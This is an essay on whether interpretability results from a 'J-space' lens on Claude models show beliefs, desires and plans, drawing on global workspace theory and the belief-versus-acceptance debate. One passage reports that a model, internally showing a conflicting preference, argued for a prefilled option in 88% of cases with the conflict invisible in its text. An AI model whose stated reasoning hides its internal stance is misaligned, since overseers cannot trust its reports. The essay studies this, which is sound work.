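Ramsey, Stich and Garon thought folk psychology requires that one belief can guide a person while another has no effect. Gurnee and colleagues came close to showing this in a language model. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish, asked it to do one of several tasks after each, and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space.

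| Task | After the exchange |
|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | The model answers "French" |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez becomes Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | The model still writes fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language | The model still notices an inserted French sentence |

The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in all these tasks, so a probe would have given the same reading each time. But this representation controlled only the answers that involved naming the language or reasoning from it. The model kept writing Spanish, so it must have had the information in another form as well.

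*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes another experiment, in which an effect depended on the model's instructions, as a belief's effect depends on desires. The model read a passage about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, which implies France without naming it, and had to name either the implied country or a different one. When the researchers removed "France" from the early part of the J-space, the model could still name France when asked to, but it said "France" about five times as often when told to name another country. Removing it from later layers made the model less likely to say "France" under either instruction. The early representation works somewhat like a belief about the right answer, which the model can use to pursue a goal, while the later one looks more like readiness to say the word.

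The J-space also contains something like plans. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight" before Sonnet 4.5 had begun the next line. When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the model wrote "the morning light" instead of "the coming fight", so the planned rhyme had affected the word before it.

The method still falls short of Chalmers's goal because it finds concepts rather than propositions. As Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, a reading of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model connects them. Chalmers describes a method by Feng and colleagues that does a little better. It uses one probe to find names, another to find countries, and a third to determine which name goes with which country, so it can recover "Greg lives in Italy". But researchers must decide beforehand what kinds of thing to look for. Gurnee and colleagues also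 exchanged one country, month, animal or number for another across 16 kinds of question, but got the intended answer in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the change.

Most of these results come from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. The clearest result on a 2026 model comes from Opus 4.6. Suppressing the strongest contents of its J-space made its descriptions of experience flat and mechanical, as it did for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Nanda independently replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights, and reports this in a set of invited commentaries, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The experiments on Othello, truth directions and the "rabbit" couplet all used models from 2025 or earlier.

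### How far the J-space resembles a global workspace

Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s that the brain contains many specialised processors that work mostly on their own, and that we become conscious of something when it enters a workspace that all of them can use. Dehaene, Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux later suggested which neurons might form the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues borrow the theory's account of what a workspace does, but take no position on whether language models experience anything.

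The J-space resembles a workspace in several ways. The model can report the words in it and use one word for many purposes. Exchanging "France" for "China" changed the capital, the language and the continent that the model gave. When the researchers removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each point in a text, the model could still classify sentences and answer multiple-choice questions, but it failed almost all the questions with an unstated step. The removal impaired arithmetic much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly, presumably because the written steps replaced some of what the workspace would otherwise have held.

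The workspace is also limited. About 25 directions are active at once, but Dehaene and Naccache report that these amount to only around six coherent ideas. Human working memory usually holds three or four items. In the brain, something enters the workspace suddenly or not at all, an effect called ignition in the theory. Gurnee and colleagues tested for this in the model by feeding it a blend of two country names. The activity followed the proportions of the blend in early layers, but settled on one country or the other from just over a third of the way through the network.

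Dehaene and Naccache think full ignition still needs to be demonstrated. They also note that the brain sustains a thought by passing signals round in loops, whereas a language model passes them through its layers once for each token and can process them further only by writing something and reading it back. The brain's workspace probably has dedicated neurons, but the J-space shares its units with the model's other processing. Dehaene and Naccache are sympathetic critics, since they helped develop the theory and Anthropic's team ran some of the analyses in response to their questions.

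Many processes can read the J-space, and the effects depend on the task. Unless psychofunctionalism is true, this matters more for beliefs and desires than the resemblance to the brain.

### Belief or acceptance

Friedman and Duede object that these methods cannot distinguish belief from acceptance, Bratman's term for treating something as true for practical purposes. Suppose the robot has weak evidence that the hall floor is wet. It plans as if the floor were wet when it carries hot tea, and as if the floor were dry when it carries an empty cup. Its evidence is the same both times, so its belief stays the same and only what it takes for granted changes. An accepted proposition can guide action, fit with others and occur across many subjects, so it can easily pass the tests for belief.

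To separate belief from acceptance, we have to vary the situation. Beliefs should change with the evidence. If only the stakes change, acceptance can change but beliefs should stay the same. Friedman and Duede conclude that research on language models should begin with how they behave in many kinds of conversation, with different instructions, tools and histories. They think studies of a model's internal workings are worth pursuing but can't provide most of the answer.

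The objection is right about existing truth probes, which researchers have mostly trained on lists of isolated statements, but it doesn't count against examining internal states. We could apply a probe while the robot carries tea and again while it carries an empty cup, then repeat both tests with better evidence about the floor. If the probe's reading changed with the evidence but not with the stakes, it would be a better candidate for a belief than anything the robot's behaviour alone could reveal, since in both cases the behaviour changes with the tea. Friedman and Duede describe working out suitable data for such a probe as a research task, not as impossible.

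Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, argues nearly the opposite. He criticises Microsoft researchers who inferred that GPT-4 was intelligent from its answers to tests like those psychologists use. A child who passes such a test is unlikely to be only mimicking intelligence, because we already know that her brain is much like an adult's. We have no such background knowledge about a language model. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do sums by tapping his hoof, was reading his handler's unintended cues. Grzankowski thinks we have to study a model's representations and algorithms to rule out something similar.

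The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Clever Hans, the horse that appeared to do arithmetic, was reading cues from his questioners. Investigators can detect this kind of trick from behavior alone, by having someone who doesn't know the answer ask the question. But they have to suspect the trick first, and looking inside a model can suggest tricks that nobody would have guessed.

### Whose beliefs they would be

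In 2023, Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggested that we think of chatbots as playing roles. They argued that a model trained on human writing can continue a conversation as many different characters, and that talk of what it believes or wants is best understood as talk about the character. One of their examples is the game of twenty questions. A human player picks an object at the start and answers questions about it. A model may reply that it has picked an object, but apparently it has not, because if we rerun its final answer, it can name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies.

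When Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, the lens showed "soccer" just before the answer, and replacing it with "rugby" changed the answer. At that moment, at least, there was a fact about which sport the model was going to name. But the researchers took the reading at the last step before the answer, so the experiment doesn't show that a model playing twenty questions chooses early and keeps to its choice.

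They also compared Sonnet 4.5 with its base model, the version trained only to predict text, before it was trained as an assistant. When Sonnet 4.5 began to reply as one of 40 characters, including a demon and a poet, the lens often showed "fictional" and "disclaimer". It did not show these words when the model was answering as Claude. Neither word was prominent in the base model on the same texts. Something in the trained model therefore distinguishes its usual character from the others, although the usual character could be another role that it plays more often.

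In another test, the researchers found out which of two outcomes the model preferred, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food, and then started its reply with the other choice. The lens showed a capitalised "BUT" far more strongly than when they started the reply with the preferred outcome. Yet in 88% of cases, the model went on to argue for the choice it had been given, and someone reading only the text would have missed the conflict. The researchers did not show that "BUT" affected the argument, so it could be a trace of a preference that had no effect at the time.

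Shanahan's view is compatible with functionalism if we ask which states keep their effects when the role changes. Suppose the owner asks the robot to talk like a pirate and fetch her cup. The robot says the cup is in the captain's cabin, then drives to the kitchen and picks it up. The pirate's belief about the cabin controls only what the robot says, while the belief about the kitchen controls where the robot goes. An engineer could check this by changing the belief about the kitchen while the robot is still talking like a pirate.
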